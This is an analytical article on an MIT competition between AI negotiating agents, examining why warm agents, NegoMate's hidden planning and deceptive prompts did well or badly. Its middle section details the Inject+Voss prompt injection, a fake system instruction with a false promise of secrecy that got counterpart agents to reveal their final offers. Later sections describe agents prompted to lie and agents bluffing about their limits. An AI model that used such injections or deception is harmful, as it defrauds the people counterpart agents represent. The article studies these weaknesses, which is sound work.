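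*Smooth-Talking Bots*, a 2025 conference abstract that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, reports an experiment in which people bargained with AI negotiators whose warmth and dominance the experimenters had set. This design rules out the possibility that warm bots simply had better designers. However, the experiment concerns how people respond to a bot's personality, while the competition concerns how GPT-4o-mini responds to it, so neither can replace the other. In the supplement to the competition study, the researchers used 228 cases from the experiment to compare human and AI satisfaction ratings.

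*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) varied the personality traits of simulated participants in hiring negotiations. Greater agreeableness, a trait close to warmth, led to fewer points whether the stakes were high or low. This contradicts the competition's overall result but matches its result for completed deals. Agreeableness may not have been able to prevent many failed negotiations in that setting, for instance because few were at risk of failing, which would leave only its negative effect on points.

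*Communicating with warmth in distributive negotiations is surprisingly counter-productive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2017) reported that a warm style backfired when people bargained over price. In one of its studies, 103 people read warm and tough offer messages and rated how likely each was to lead to a sale and, separately, to a substantial discount. The distinction also matters for the competition, because a friendly buyer can be more likely to get the chair and still pay more for it.

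### Is warmth the same as Axelrod's niceness?

Michelle Vaccaro, the study's lead author, said in MIT Sloan's announcement that just as "nice" strategies succeeded in Axelrod's tournaments, warm agents succeeded in hers. The first version of the study goes further and presents its findings as strong support for his work. The two results have something in common, but they concern different properties.

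Axelrod called a program nice if it never defected first, which anyone could verify from its moves. Warmth in the competition, by contrast, is a manner that a designer asks for, and an agent can combine it with almost any action. Therapist 2.0, for example, was instructed to build rapport with its counterparts and then use what it had learned to claim as much value as possible. It scored 95 for warmth, but it is hard to say whether it would count as nice in Axelrod's sense.

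The reasons for success also differ. Axelrod's programs could punish a defection on later moves, while the agents in the competition met for a single conversation. A warm agent did well because fewer counterparts walked away, and those that reached a deal with it tended to get better terms than they would have from a colder agent.

The two tournaments were alike mainly in their scoring, which added up each entrant's own results and ignored whether it had beaten its opponent. Tit-for-tat could never outscore the program it was playing, and a warm agent's counterpart typically gained more from the warmth than the agent did. Both strategies still succeeded because they avoided outcomes that were bad for both sides, which were mutual defection for tit-for-tat and impasse for warm agents. If the scoring had rewarded agents for claiming more than their counterparts, warmth would probably have been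 a disadvantage.

The results also differ in strength. Niceness separated the top eight programs in Axelrod's first tournament from all the others, whereas warmth and dominance together explain only about 10% to 27% of the differences in what agents earned for themselves in the three prize-round exercises. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier negotiations, where the effect of warmth might grow or change. That would be closer to Axelrod's game, because an agent that had charmed its counterpart into an unfair price would have to negotiate with that counterpart again.

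## How did designers exploit the other side's agents?

In the competition's most successful exploit, an agent called Inject+Voss got counterparts to write down the last offer they would make, then accepted it. The agent won the prize for most value claimed but ranked near the bottom for counterpart satisfaction. Its designer, Taivo Pungas, is the chief information officer of Pactum, which sells negotiation software. His account and the prompt that Vaccaro and colleagues published show how the exploit worked and what else he tried.

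### The two parts of Inject+Voss

"Inject" refers to *prompt injection*, putting text in a message that the receiving model follows as an instruction, against its own side's interest. "Voss" is Chris Voss, author of the negotiation book *Never Split the Difference*, who recommends answering an unwelcome offer with the question "How am I supposed to do that?"

The Inject+Voss prompt told the agent to start by asking for an offer on each term by name. The agent then sent a fixed message that, according to MIT Sloan, looked like a system instruction. It asked the counterpart to list its planned offers, including its last one, and falsely promised that the sender would not see the answer. If the counterpart complied, the agent accepted the last offer on the list.

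If the counterpart did not comply, the agent was to ask Voss's question after every offer, never end the conversation, and accept an offer only after hearing exactly the same one five times in a row. Pungas and the first version of the study describe the question as a reply to offers worse than those the counterpart had disclosed, but the published prompt applies it to any offer.

In a published example, Inject+Voss sold the chair to an agent called Joe's Negotiator in four messages. The buyer offered $100 and mentioned that a local store charged about $120. Inject+Voss replied with both Voss's question and the injected request. The buyer then listed offers of $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted the $120. Since the buyer could have paid the same at the store, the seller gained the whole $80 surplus and the buyer gained nothing. At the buyer's opening offer of $100, the seller would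 have gained $60 and the buyer $20.

The five-repetition rule can push a counterpart towards its limit even if the counterpart discloses nothing. Suppose a buyer ignores the injected request and offers $70 for the chair. Each time Inject+Voss asks Voss's question, the buyer adds $5, until it reaches $100 and stays there. Inject+Voss accepts once the buyer has offered $100 five times, and has gained $30 without naming a price or giving a reason. The risk is that the buyer leaves before then.

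The rules also left Inject+Voss open to exploitation because they set no minimum price. A buyer that saw through the request could have listed a false last offer of $50, and the prompt would have required Inject+Voss to accept it. A buyer that repeated $45 five times could have bought the chair for $45. The strategy depended on other agents answering honestly and giving way when questioned.

### Why disclosure bound the counterpart

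Pungas noticed that agents tended to stick to whatever preferences they had disclosed, which he attributes to "a kind of digital self-consistency". This is plausible because a language model writes each message as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier messages. If it has already offered $120, it is less likely to write a message insisting on $100, because that would contradict the offer. A model could claim to have misspoken, as a person might, but few designers would have thought to tell it to.

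Self-consistency may have mattered less to Inject+Voss than Pungas suggests. The buyer's list in the chair sale was a set of offers, and Inject+Voss closed the deal by accepting one before the buyer could withdraw it. Neither Pungas nor Vaccaro and colleagues tested the self-consistency explanation. An experimenter could test it by having an agent disclose its limit, deleting the disclosure from the conversation in half the cases, and comparing the resulting deals.

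Besides revealing a hidden number, the request led Joe's Negotiator to raise its own bid twice without hearing a counteroffer. The scenario gave the agent the store's price but no series of offers, so the model made up the series when asked, unless its designer had supplied one.

### What Pungas learned by trial and error

Designers had only a text box to write in, and Pungas says they had to learn everything else by experiment. Each designer's prompt was a small part of a much longer one, which often overrode it. Pungas struggled even to make his agent send a fixed message word for word.

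He also learned that the software passed the negotiation messages to the models as "user" messages with labels for the two roles. Chat models normally receive user messages from the person they are there to help, so this format probably made a model more likely to comply with its counterpart's requests. The organisers did not compare this format with another, so the size of the effect is unknown.

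The standard preface may also have helped him, because it told agents to rely only on their designers' advice. If that advice did not mention keeping limits private, the preface discouraged the agent from following this basic rule of bargaining.

Two of Pungas's ideas failed completely. He tried to convince agents that they had already offered him a good price, and he tried to trigger behaviour that models learn in safety training. The first failure fits his point about self-consistency. The tendency that held agents to their earlier offers could also lead them to reject a claimed offer that did not appear in their earlier messages.

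Pungas also bargained with other designers' agents himself. The competition had a separate part for this, in which 259 people had held 1,550 negotiations by the time of the study's first version. That is fewer than eight per agent, and the organisers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100. Pungas's experiences are useful examples, but he does not say how many negotiations he held or how often each tactic worked.

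One designer told agents that he had lost the paper with their offers and asked for a reminder. Agents often responded by revealing how far they would go, and he says the answer was usually close to their absolute limit, if not always the limit itself. The excuse is simpler than the injected message in Inject+Voss, which imitated a system instruction and promised secrecy. Its success suggests that designers did not need a technical disguise to exploit agents.

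Pungas's other tactic was to start at a reasonable price and then propose terms that were steadily worse for the other agent, adding an absurd extra each time, such as a bag of chips or a wedding invitation. The extras kept the conversation going while he searched for the agent's limit, and he kept pushing until it accepted its minimum. They may have worked because they made each worse offer look like an exchange rather than a plain price cut, which a seller has an obvious reason to refuse. The extras did not affect his score.

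He also concluded that many negotiations failed because the agents never discussed all the terms. This is why Inject+Voss named each term at the start. His explanation may apply to the rental contract, which he says had three terms, and to the employment contract, which had four. But it cannot be the main reason for impasses in general, because almost a third of the chair sales, which had only one term, also failed.

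Pungas uses these weaknesses to argue for hybrid systems, in which a language model handles the conversation and conventional software checks the numbers. He is an officer of a company in this business, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The published prompt and transcript show that the injection could work, but his account is the only evidence for the tactics he used by hand.

### A high profit and dissatisfied counterparts

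Between the two versions of the study, Inject+Voss slipped from first to second for value claimed and improved slightly for subjective value, from the bottom 4% to the bottom 12%. Walsh, writing about the final article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, calls Inject+Voss "one of the agents most successful at claiming value" but gives no percentile for satisfaction.

The overall ranking penalised this combination heavily. The organisers' weights are not public, but a simplified ranking based only on value claimed and subjective value can illustrate the effect. In the first version, Inject+Voss would score about 100 for value claimed and 4 for subjective value, while NegoMate, the overall winner, would score 93 and 97. With equal weights, Inject+Voss would average 52 and NegoMate 95. Inject+Voss would have finished ahead only if value claimed made up more than 93% of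 the total weight.

The prize for most value claimed ranked agents by profit alone, so it did not penalise Inject+Voss for its counterparts' dissatisfaction. Pungas won that prize. Inject+Voss came out at or near the top of the ranking, even though impasses counted against it there too.

Inject+Voss might not have won a profit ranking that combined all three exercises. The fuller version reports value claimed in dollars for the price negotiations and points separately for the contracts. NegoMate earned the most points, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not give Inject+Voss's place on points.

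Impasses alone could explain the poor satisfaction score, though the first version interprets it as a sign that counterparts found these negotiations deeply unsatisfactory. If Inject+Voss ranked at about the same percentile in the chair sale as it did overall, its average rating there was about 4.6 or 4.7. Ratings averaged roughly 5.7 after a deal and 3.4 after an impasse, so it would have received that average by closing 52% to 57% of its sales, even if the buyers who reached a deal were as satisfied as usual.

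An agent with such a low deal rate could still have made a high profit. If it closed 55% of its negotiations and took the whole $80 each time, as it did against Joe's Negotiator, it would average $44 per negotiation, far above the field's average and not much below the best agent's $49.13. This estimate would fit a prompt that told the agent to question every offer until the counterpart stopped conceding or left.

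### Obeying a counterpart's text

Inject+Voss and Pungas's own tactics exploited three weaknesses. An agent may obey text written by its counterpart, volunteer private information, or concede because the other side keeps asking. It can have one of these weaknesses without the others.

Obedience is the weakness most specific to machines. Walsh writes that people would probably recognise the injected request as inappropriate, while language models may comply because developers design them to follow instructions. The researchers have not published results for the same message sent to human negotiators, so this difference is still an expectation.

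NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes a related threat called *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email or a website. A negotiating agent is more exposed than an agent reading a website because the attacker is its counterpart, whose messages it cannot ignore because they also contain the offers.

Newer models remain vulnerable to injection in general. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long public contest in which attackers tried to make agents running on 22 leading models break their policies. Of the 1.8 million injection attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. The researchers then used the contest data to build a test set of attacks, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time across the agents they tested.

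The first rate includes every attempt, good or bad, while the second measures what attackers can do once they know which attacks work. If each attempt had an independent one-in-30 chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 21 tries. Real attempts are not independent, but a counterpart that can negotiate repeatedly with the same company's agent can also learn from its failures.

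The contest did not test negotiators, so its figures do not measure how often a newer model would list its planned offers for a counterpart. A request for those offers is also harder to recognise as an attack than, say, an instruction to delete a file, because asking for the other side's best offer is a normal part of bargaining. The injected message differed from a normal request mainly in its false promise of secrecy and its official appearance.

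### Volunteering private information

Agents also volunteered information. In all six chair negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues published in their supplement, the buyer told the seller that it could get a similar chair for $120. Three buyers said so in the first message, before the seller had named a price.

If the seller asks for $200, a buyer that can pay $120 elsewhere has a reason to say so. But if the seller might have accepted $70, mentioning the alternative reveals that the buyer would be no worse off paying $120. Joe's Negotiator made this mistake before Inject+Voss had sent any messages.

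Sellers disclosed their alternatives in two of the six negotiations. One seller, Loser, was trying to negotiate badly. The other, The Art of the Deal, had been prompted never to show weakness, but it told the buyer twice that the store would pay only $40 for the chair, apparently without treating this as a weakness.

The buyer did not use the disclosure and still offered $120. Revealing a limit does harm only if the counterpart uses it, which may explain why careless agents did not always do badly. Therapist 2.0's prompt told it to keep its own limits secret and to aim for a price near any limit its counterpart revealed. It relied on sympathetic questions and did not use prompt injection.

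Vaccaro and colleagues chose these six negotiations as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem was, and all six involved GPT-4o-mini. The researchers promised to release all the transcripts once a journal had accepted the study, which would let others count how often the problem occurred. Estimating how common it is with newer models would require the same count on their negotiations. One defence is to keep an agent's limits out of its messages, which NegoMate's designer took steps to do.

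### Conceding under repetition

An agent that keeps its limit secret can still give up most of its gains in small steps. Therapist 2.0 sold the chair for $126 after lowering its price from $135 to $130 and then $128, while the buyer asked for $125 three times. The buyer also conceded too much, moving unprompted to $125 after first asking for a price closer to the store's $120.

In these two published sales, Therapist 2.0 earned $6 more through friendly persistence than Inject+Voss did through injection. The examples were hand-picked and involved different buyers, so they do not show which method works better overall, but they do show that an exploit does not need technical trickery. A software limit of $120 on the buyer's side would have stopped the sale at $126 but allowed the one at $120, in which the buyer also gained nothing.

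There is some evidence that newer models concede readily. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared how 216 people, several leading language models and statistical agents built for the task played the same bargaining games. The language models favoured cautious proposals that conceded more. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, though others often rejected them.

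People bargaining with people and language models bargaining with language models earned similar totals, so conceding did not clearly hurt the models when they faced one another. The comparison does not show how the models would do against an opponent like Pungas, who keeps asking for more because he expects them to give way. Tending to make generous proposals is also different from giving way when an opponent repeats a demand.

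Shah, Agarwal and colleagues offer a more direct way to measure that in *LLM Rationalis?*. They fit a curve to each side's offers and use it to calculate two numbers, one for the timing of concessions and one for how rigid the offers are. They apply the method to people and four language models. An experimenter could use it to test the weakness by sending one group of agents a new argument in each message and another group the same demand over and over. If both groups conceded equally, repetition alone would be enough to win concessions.

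Differences between models also affect which agents can exploit others. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes research in which AI agents negotiating consumer deals differed widely in skill, so a user with a weaker agent may get a worse deal. In the MIT competition, both sides ran on the same model, so Inject+Voss's advantage came from its prompt alone.

Newer models are better negotiators than GPT-4o-mini. In *PieArena* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students. Better bargaining should help an agent resist repeated demands, but it may not stop it from obeying a message that looks like an instruction from its own system.

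## What did the overall winner do differently?

The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote a detailed analysis and a plan before making its first offer, and its designer tried to hide that text from the counterpart. It closed more deals than most agents and earned the most points on the contracts. It is unclear whether the planning caused this success, because nobody has reported results for a version of NegoMate without it.

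### What the prompt required

NegoMate used *chain-of-thought reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A model bases what it writes on everything already in the conversation, so a written note that the store would pay only $40 for the chair can influence every later offer. An agent that replies immediately has to work out its price, arguments and tone in the same few sentences.

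According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the analysis required the agent to describe its role, rank its goals, and estimate how much each feature or issue mattered to those goals. The agent also had to set a range of acceptable prices and a limit at which it would walk away. It then had to consider what the counterpart probably wanted and what each side knew that the other did not. Finally, it compared several strategies in a decision matrix, a table that rates each option by the same criteria.

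The prompt then asked for a six-line summary of the plan: an opening stance, the main arguments, a concession plan, a target, a bottom line and creative alternatives. The agent was to follow this summary throughout the negotiation and adapt it to new information.

Most of this is ordinary textbook advice. In MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI meets negotiation*, Curhan says that prompts that guide a model step by step can mirror the way people prepare. But NegoMate prepared for every negotiation (MIT Sloan, 2026), which no person would do.

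The prompt also told NegoMate never to name a price first, whether it was buying or selling. Therapist 2.0's designer had given the opposite advice, to open with an extreme offer.

NegoMate's prompt was not especially polished. It described the agent as a "buyer or seller" and had blank fields for the item and its initial price, which the designer could not fill in because the same prompt had to serve for all three exercises. NegoMate did best in the contract negotiations, even though its prompt did not mention the roles it had to play there: landlord, tenant, recruiter and job candidate. The model must have taken the facts it needed from the organisers' instructions.

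### A sale to Elite Negotiator

In the published chair negotiation, NegoMate was the seller. The buyer, Elite Negotiator, opened at $80 and mentioned that similar chairs cost about $120 at a local store. NegoMate then wrote an analysis in which its main goal was to get the highest possible price. Its other goals were to sell quickly, avoid taking the store's $40 and stay on good terms with the buyer. It planned to thank the buyer, point to the chair's condition and original price of $200, and go no lower than $100.

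In its first message, NegoMate made those two arguments and asked how much further the buyer would go. The buyer raised its offer to $100 before NegoMate had named a price. NegoMate asked for $120, and the buyer went back down to $90. NegoMate then asked for $110, the buyer returned to $100, and they eventually agreed on that price, which gave NegoMate $60 of the $80 available.

The plan may have mattered when the buyer offered $90. That was $50 more than the store would pay, so an agent without a planned limit might well have accepted. Holding out earned NegoMate another $10, but it would have lost the $50 if the buyer had left. Setting a limit so far above the seller's BATNA makes sense only if most buyers give way.

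NegoMate made mistakes despite its planning. After the buyer lowered its offer to $90, NegoMate wrote a message accepting "your offer of $100", then another asking for $110. The buyer answered only the second message.

NegoMate also wrote its plan after the buyer's opening offer, because the buyer spoke first. Its limit of $100 was exactly halfway between that offer and the store's price of $120, so the offer may have influenced the limit. If NegoMate had planned before the offer, it might have aimed for a higher price.

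### Where NegoMate's points came from

In the fuller version of the study, NegoMate ranked first for points earned in the contract negotiations, second for subjective value and third for value created (about the 99th percentile). In the first version, it was also in the 99th percentile for value creation, as well as the 97th for subjective value and the 93rd for value claiming, and it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations.

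NegoMate probably came first in both contract exercises. In the fuller version, the highest average was 1,882 points in the employment negotiation and 2,460 in the rental one. The highest average across the two was 2,171, exactly halfway between those figures, so the same agent must have had both top scores.

NegoMate's high rate of reaching deals can explain most of this lead. If it closed 81% of its contracts and split the points evenly each time, then at the average deal values it would have earned about 1,830 points per employment negotiation and 2,310 per rental negotiation, compared with 1,634 and 1,900 for the average agent. That accounts for about four-fifths of its lead in the employment negotiation and nearly three-quarters in the rental one. To earn the rest, it needed only 51% of the points in a typical employment deal and 53% in a typical rental deal. These estimates are rough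 because the 81% comes from the first version and covers all the exercises together.

The first version says NegoMate found opportunities for both sides to gain. NegoMate's deal rate is a simpler explanation for the value it created, because completed contracts differed little in total value. An agent that closed 81% of its contracts on ordinary terms would have been about two standard deviations above average for value created.

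### Keeping the plan private

GPT-4o-mini had no built-in private space for reasoning, so everything it wrote in a turn was a single piece of text. The tournament software passed messages from one agent to the other. If the plan had gone out with the message, Elite Negotiator could have read that NegoMate would accept $100 and would have had no reason to offer more. Such a leak would harm NegoMate more than an agent that never planned, because NegoMate's analysis put its target, limit and intended concessions in one place.

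The prompt told the model to write its analysis and strategy between labelled tags. Software can use such tags to delete the private part and forward the rest. The plan also has to stay in the agent's own copy of the conversation, or the agent can't follow it in later turns.

Tags do not hide text by themselves, so the other model can read what is between them if the software forwards the whole turn. The first version of the study says that the prompt included "technical safeguards" against this, but does not describe them.

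The chair sale does not show whether they worked. Right after NegoMate wrote its plan, the buyer offered exactly $100, which it might have done if it had read the plan. But the buyer described this as meeting in the middle, and $100 is midway between its first offer and the store's price. Its later offer of $90 also suggests that it did not know NegoMate's limit.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) argues that an agent's concessions and the timing of its replies can reveal its limit even when cryptography protects the number itself. NegoMate asked for $120, then $110, and settled at $100. A counterpart that recognised this pattern over several sales could learn to wait for the final concession. The paper proposes making the agent's behaviour partly random so that its concessions reveal less.

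### Withholding a limit and lying about it

NegoMate kept its limit private without misstating it, telling the buyer truthfully that it would "prefer" $120. Therapist 2.0, in its own chair sale, misstated its limit by saying that $125 was "a bit lower than I can go", although its alternative was to sell to the store for $40.

A seller that states a false limit can also lose a deal. If NegoMate had claimed $110 was its lowest price, a buyer willing to pay no more than $105 might have left, even though $100 would have suited both.

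The published part of NegoMate's prompt contains no instruction to make false statements, and the MIT organisers gave no points for deception as such. Some contests do reward deception. For example, the *Automated Negotiation League*, part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), rewards agents both for the agreements they reach and for how well they deceive their opponents.

### Did the planning cause the win?

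NegoMate is a single agent whose prompt differed from the others in many ways. Its rule against naming a price first could have helped it in the chair sale, because many buyers volunteered the store's price. NegoMate was also prompted to seek "mutually beneficial solutions", and it thanks the buyer or expresses appreciation in every message of the published sale. Warm agents generally closed more deals, so NegoMate might have closed many of its deals without any written analysis.

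The standard preface told agents to ignore what they knew about negotiation, which may also have made planning look more valuable than it usually is. Prompts that explained how to prepare supplied some of this knowledge again, but agents with short prompts had to do without it. A company deploying a negotiating agent has no reason to include such a preface, so its agent might prepare sensibly with less instruction.

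A direct test would need four versions of NegoMate: one with both the analysis and the tactics and friendly aims in the rest of the prompt, one with only the analysis, one with only the tactics and aims, and one with neither. A fifth version could send the analysis to the counterpart, to measure the effect of hiding it. By the organisers' estimate, about 200 negotiations per version would be enough for a stable ranking.

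The closest available test is in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025). The researchers started with agents that used ReAct, a standard method in which a model writes a thought before each action. They also told the agents to reason explicitly about the opponent, for example about what the seller's costs might be. The table shows the agents' bargaining scores against Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model.

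| Model and task | ReAct | ReAct with reasoning about the opponent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one product | 1.120 | 1.636 | 46% |
| GPT-4o, several products | 1.045 | 1.572 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one product | 1.708 | 1.832 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, several products | 1.638 | 1.774 | 8% |

This supports one part of NegoMate's method, assessing the counterpart. The agents in both columns reasoned before they acted, so the comparison does not measure the value of reasoning itself. The benefit also depended heavily on what the agents already did. The researchers' own prompting method already encouraged such reasoning, and adding the same instruction to it raised both models' scores by only 2% to 3%.

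*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) illustrates how an agent's reasoning can change. With the ReAct method, a buyer considered vague tactics, such as feigning disinterest or adding pressure, without working out anything useful about the price. When given examples and feedback that directed its attention to the seller, the buyer estimated from earlier offers that the seller's cost was probably close to $400, and used that estimate to judge whether a deal was feasible.

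Reasoning can also make a model less cooperative. PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the players. It shared its points 96% of the time when it answered directly, and less often when prompted to reason step by step. A bargaining agent that reasons only about its own payoff might similarly make fewer concessions and lose deals, though this experiment did not involve negotiation. NegoMate may have avoided this problem because its analysis included a good relationship among its goals.

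### Models that reason without being told to

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the software normally sends only the answer to the other side. A designer who uses such a model gets two parts of NegoMate's method, thinking before replying and hiding those thoughts from the opponent, without asking for them.

It is harder to say whether built-in reasoning makes a model a better negotiator. GPT-5 has built-in reasoning and did well on the MBA-course scenarios in *PieArena*, but it also differs from GPT-4o-mini in size and training, so that result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The comparisons of ReAct agents used models without built-in reasoning. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off, against the same opponents and with the same prompt, would give a clearer answer.

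Telling a model to think before answering probably adds little if it already does so. More specific instructions could still help, such as to estimate the other side's alternative to a deal or to let the other side name the first price. A written plan may also keep an agent consistent. If the software discards the model's private reasoning after each turn, the agent has to work out its limit again and might change its answer if the counterpart persists.

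NegoMate's advantage also came partly from facing agents that had prepared less. If all the agents had planned equally well, they could not all have claimed more than half in a price negotiation with a fixed $80 to divide, though they could still have gained by reaching more deals.

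## Did agents told to deceive win?

The MIT competition did not score honesty or lying, so its direct evidence on deception comes from a few published prompts and their results, which are mixed. The Art of the Deal, an agent explicitly told to lie, did badly. Inject+Voss, which falsely promised its counterparts secrecy, came first or second for value claimed. Therapist 2.0 was not told to lie but misled a buyer in its published sale, and it did well on every measure MIT Sloan mentions for it.

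### Three prompts

The designer of the agent The Art of the Deal modelled it on Donald Trump's book of that name and told it to "lie, deceive, and manipulate to win at all costs". The prompt, which Vaccaro and colleagues published, then lists nine principles. One deals directly with deception, instructing the agent to lie about deadlines, make up facts and exaggerate how many others want the deal. Most of the others concern aggression, including extreme opening demands, personal attacks, ultimatums and threats.

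Therapist 2.0's designer told it to build rapport above all else by flattering its counterparts, agreeing with any criticism, and repeatedly asking what they wanted and what their alternatives were. The agent was then supposed to use the answers to get the best terms it could and to convince the other side that those terms were good for them. The designer forbade it to reveal its own limits but did not tell it to state false ones.

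Mr. Nice Guy's designer wanted the agent to thank its counterparts in about every second message and to act as though its own gain did not matter. When buying a table, it could say it ran a group of 21,000 people, mostly students, and promise that at least ten of them would buy tables from the seller by the next day. In return, it would ask for the first table free.

The designer may have been describing their own life, so the group may be real. But the agent was playing a stranger who wanted furniture, and it had no students to send. If a seller in the chair negotiation had accepted such an offer, Mr. Nice Guy would have claimed $120 in value, the full price of a similar chair at the store. The seller would have claimed minus $40, because it gave away a chair that the store would have bought for $40.

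| Agent | Warmth | Dominance | Deception in the prompt | Published sale, as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | Orders to invent deadlines, facts and rival offers | No deal |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | No order to lie, but orders to present its offers as good for the other side | Sold at $126 |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | Promises it could not keep and a pretence of selflessness | Sold at $80 |

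Over the whole tournament, counterparts routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, and MIT Sloan says these impasses also reduced the value the agent claimed. Therapist 2.0 was good at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving its counterparts satisfied. The announcement gives no figures for either agent.

### What the agents actually said

In its published sale, The Art of the Deal did not tell the lies its designer had ordered. It did not invent a deadline or a rival buyer. It said it couldn't sell for less than $150 and then asked for $140. It also told the buyer there was no better deal elsewhere, just after the buyer had mentioned a store with similar chairs for $120. It told the truth about the most important fact, its $40 alternative.

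The transcript does not show why the model held back. Its training may have discouraged outright fabrication, or the orders to attack and demand may have taken priority over the order to lie. One sale is not enough to tell how the agent usually behaved, but it shows that an agent told to deceive may not do so.

Therapist 2.0 told a more useful lie when it claimed it could not accept $125, but the lie added at most $1 to its gain. The buyer had already offered $125 twice, which would have given Therapist 2.0, the seller, a gain of $85, and they settled on $126. Therapist 2.0 also called a price of $128 a "win-win", although the buyer had told it about the $120 chair.

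Some other agents in the published sales also seem to have bluffed. Five of the six buyers said they had to consider their budgets. One of them, Elite Negotiator, said $120 was above its budget while naming the $120 chair at the store as its alternative. Therapist 2.0's buyer called $125 a final offer and then paid more. Vaccaro and colleagues did not publish these buyers' prompts, so the bluffs may have come from the designers' instructions or from GPT-4o-mini itself.

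If bluffing was that common, the agents in the competition did not divide cleanly into deceptive and honest ones, since an agent told to lie might rarely do so and one without that instruction might bluff whenever it talked about money.

### Why a warm agent can be dishonest

The instructions for scoring warmth did not cover truthfulness, so GPT-4.5 could give a high score to a prompt for an agent that misleads people kindly. Mr. Nice Guy and Therapist 2.0 both scored 95, although the first prompt is for an agent that pretends to be selfless and the second is for one that uses sympathy to extract information.

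An agent can also be cold and truthful. Loser, which scored zero for warmth, stated its alternative accurately and meant what it said about its price, but its buyer left.

Warmth can make deception easier, because a counterpart treated with understanding may be less likely to question whether $125 is really too low. Therapist 2.0's buyer answered its questions, thanked it for its understanding and readily agreed to pay $126. The competition did not test this effect, and the buyer might have paid just as much to a blunt seller. Either way, the finding that warm agents did better than cold ones does not show how often warm agents lied.

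### Lying and aggression in the same prompt

Walsh reports that many designers expected ruthless agents to do best. The results count against that expectation, but they do not show that lying caused the failure. The agent The Art of the Deal was prompted to insult, threaten and lie to its counterparts and to demand extreme prices. The insults, threats and extreme prices could each have driven counterparts away without the lies.

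In its published negotiation, price alone explains the impasse. The seller's last demand was $140, and the buyer left to get a similar chair for $120. A polite and honest seller that insisted on $140 would probably have lost this buyer too. Loser lost its buyer in the same way.

The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0 both opened at $150. Therapist 2.0 came down in four steps to $126, while The Art of the Deal came down only once, to $140, and got no deal. It rejected an offer of $125 as too low, though that was only $1 less than Therapist 2.0 later accepted. In this pair of sales, the agent that got a deal was the one that conceded more, and it was also the one that lied about its limit.

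The buyer also had a good enough alternative to walk away. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other behaves badly. If the store had been charging $160, the buyer might have put up with the insults and paid $140.

The warmth and dominance scores also predict a poor result for The Art of the Deal, even without information about lying. In the chair sale, each point of either trait was associated with about 6 cents more value claimed per negotiation. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 points higher than The Art of the Deal on warmth and 15 points lower on dominance, so the regression predicts it would claim about $4.80 more per negotiation, slightly more than one standard deviation. Its higher warmth alone also predicts a deal rate about 16 percentage points higher.

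These predictions do not rule out the possibility that lying hurt agents' results. If designers who wrote cold prompts also tended to tell their agents to lie, some of the harm that seems to come from coldness could have come from lying. Nobody scored the prompts for deception, so the regressions cannot separate the two effects.

### An experiment that would isolate lying

An experimenter could keep the whole of a prompt fixed and change only what it says about a rival offer. For the chair sale, this would take three versions of the same seller:

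1. The seller has only the store's $40 and mentions no other buyer.
2. The seller really has an offer of $70 from another buyer and mentions it.
3. The seller has only the store's $40 but claims to have an offer of $70.

The difference in profit between the first version and the third would show whether lying raises profit. The second version would show how counterparts respond to the same claim when it is true. If the true and false claims led to similar prices and deal rates, that would suggest that counterparts could not tell them apart. Without the second version, a gain from lying might come just from the seller mentioning a competitor.

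Each version would need a polite and an aggressive form, with the same opening price and the same plan for concessions. If lying helped the polite sellers and hurt the aggressive ones, an average over the two would hide both effects. The experimenter would also have to check in the transcripts whether the agents told to lie had done so, since The Art of the Deal apparently did not lie in its published sale.

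*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a 2022 study of the board game Diplomacy, uses this kind of control for a different question. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and can make agreements. The researchers gave all their agents the same trained strategy and method of choosing moves, but let only some of them negotiate. Those agents won up to 2.49 times as often as the others under one set of negotiation rules, and 56% more often under another. Because the agents were otherwise the same, the advantage must have come from negotiating. To test lying in the same way, every agent must be able to talk and only some must be willing to deceive.

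Such a test would be cheap. An experimenter could take 20 different prompts, write all six forms of each, and have every resulting seller negotiate once with each of the 197 agents from the prize round, for a total of 23,640 negotiations. The amounts of text and the prices that Vaccaro and colleagues list for GPT-4o-mini imply a cost of about 90 cents per thousand chair negotiations, or roughly $21 in all. (Their own total of 39 cents per thousand seems to count only the text the model writes, not the text it reads.) Using 20 prompts would also help ensure that the result didn't depend on the wording of one.

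### What an undiscovered lie is worth

Theory gives some reason to expect lying to help agents in a tournament like this one. In the earlier example of the bicycle sale, a shop has offered Ana $100, and Ben can buy a similar bicycle elsewhere for $180. If they tell each other their alternatives and settle halfway, at $140, each gains $40.

Now suppose Ana claims that another buyer has offered her $150. If Ben believes her, the halfway price is $165, so Ana gains $65 and Ben gains $15. The lie moves $25 from Ben to Ana, half of her $50 exaggeration.

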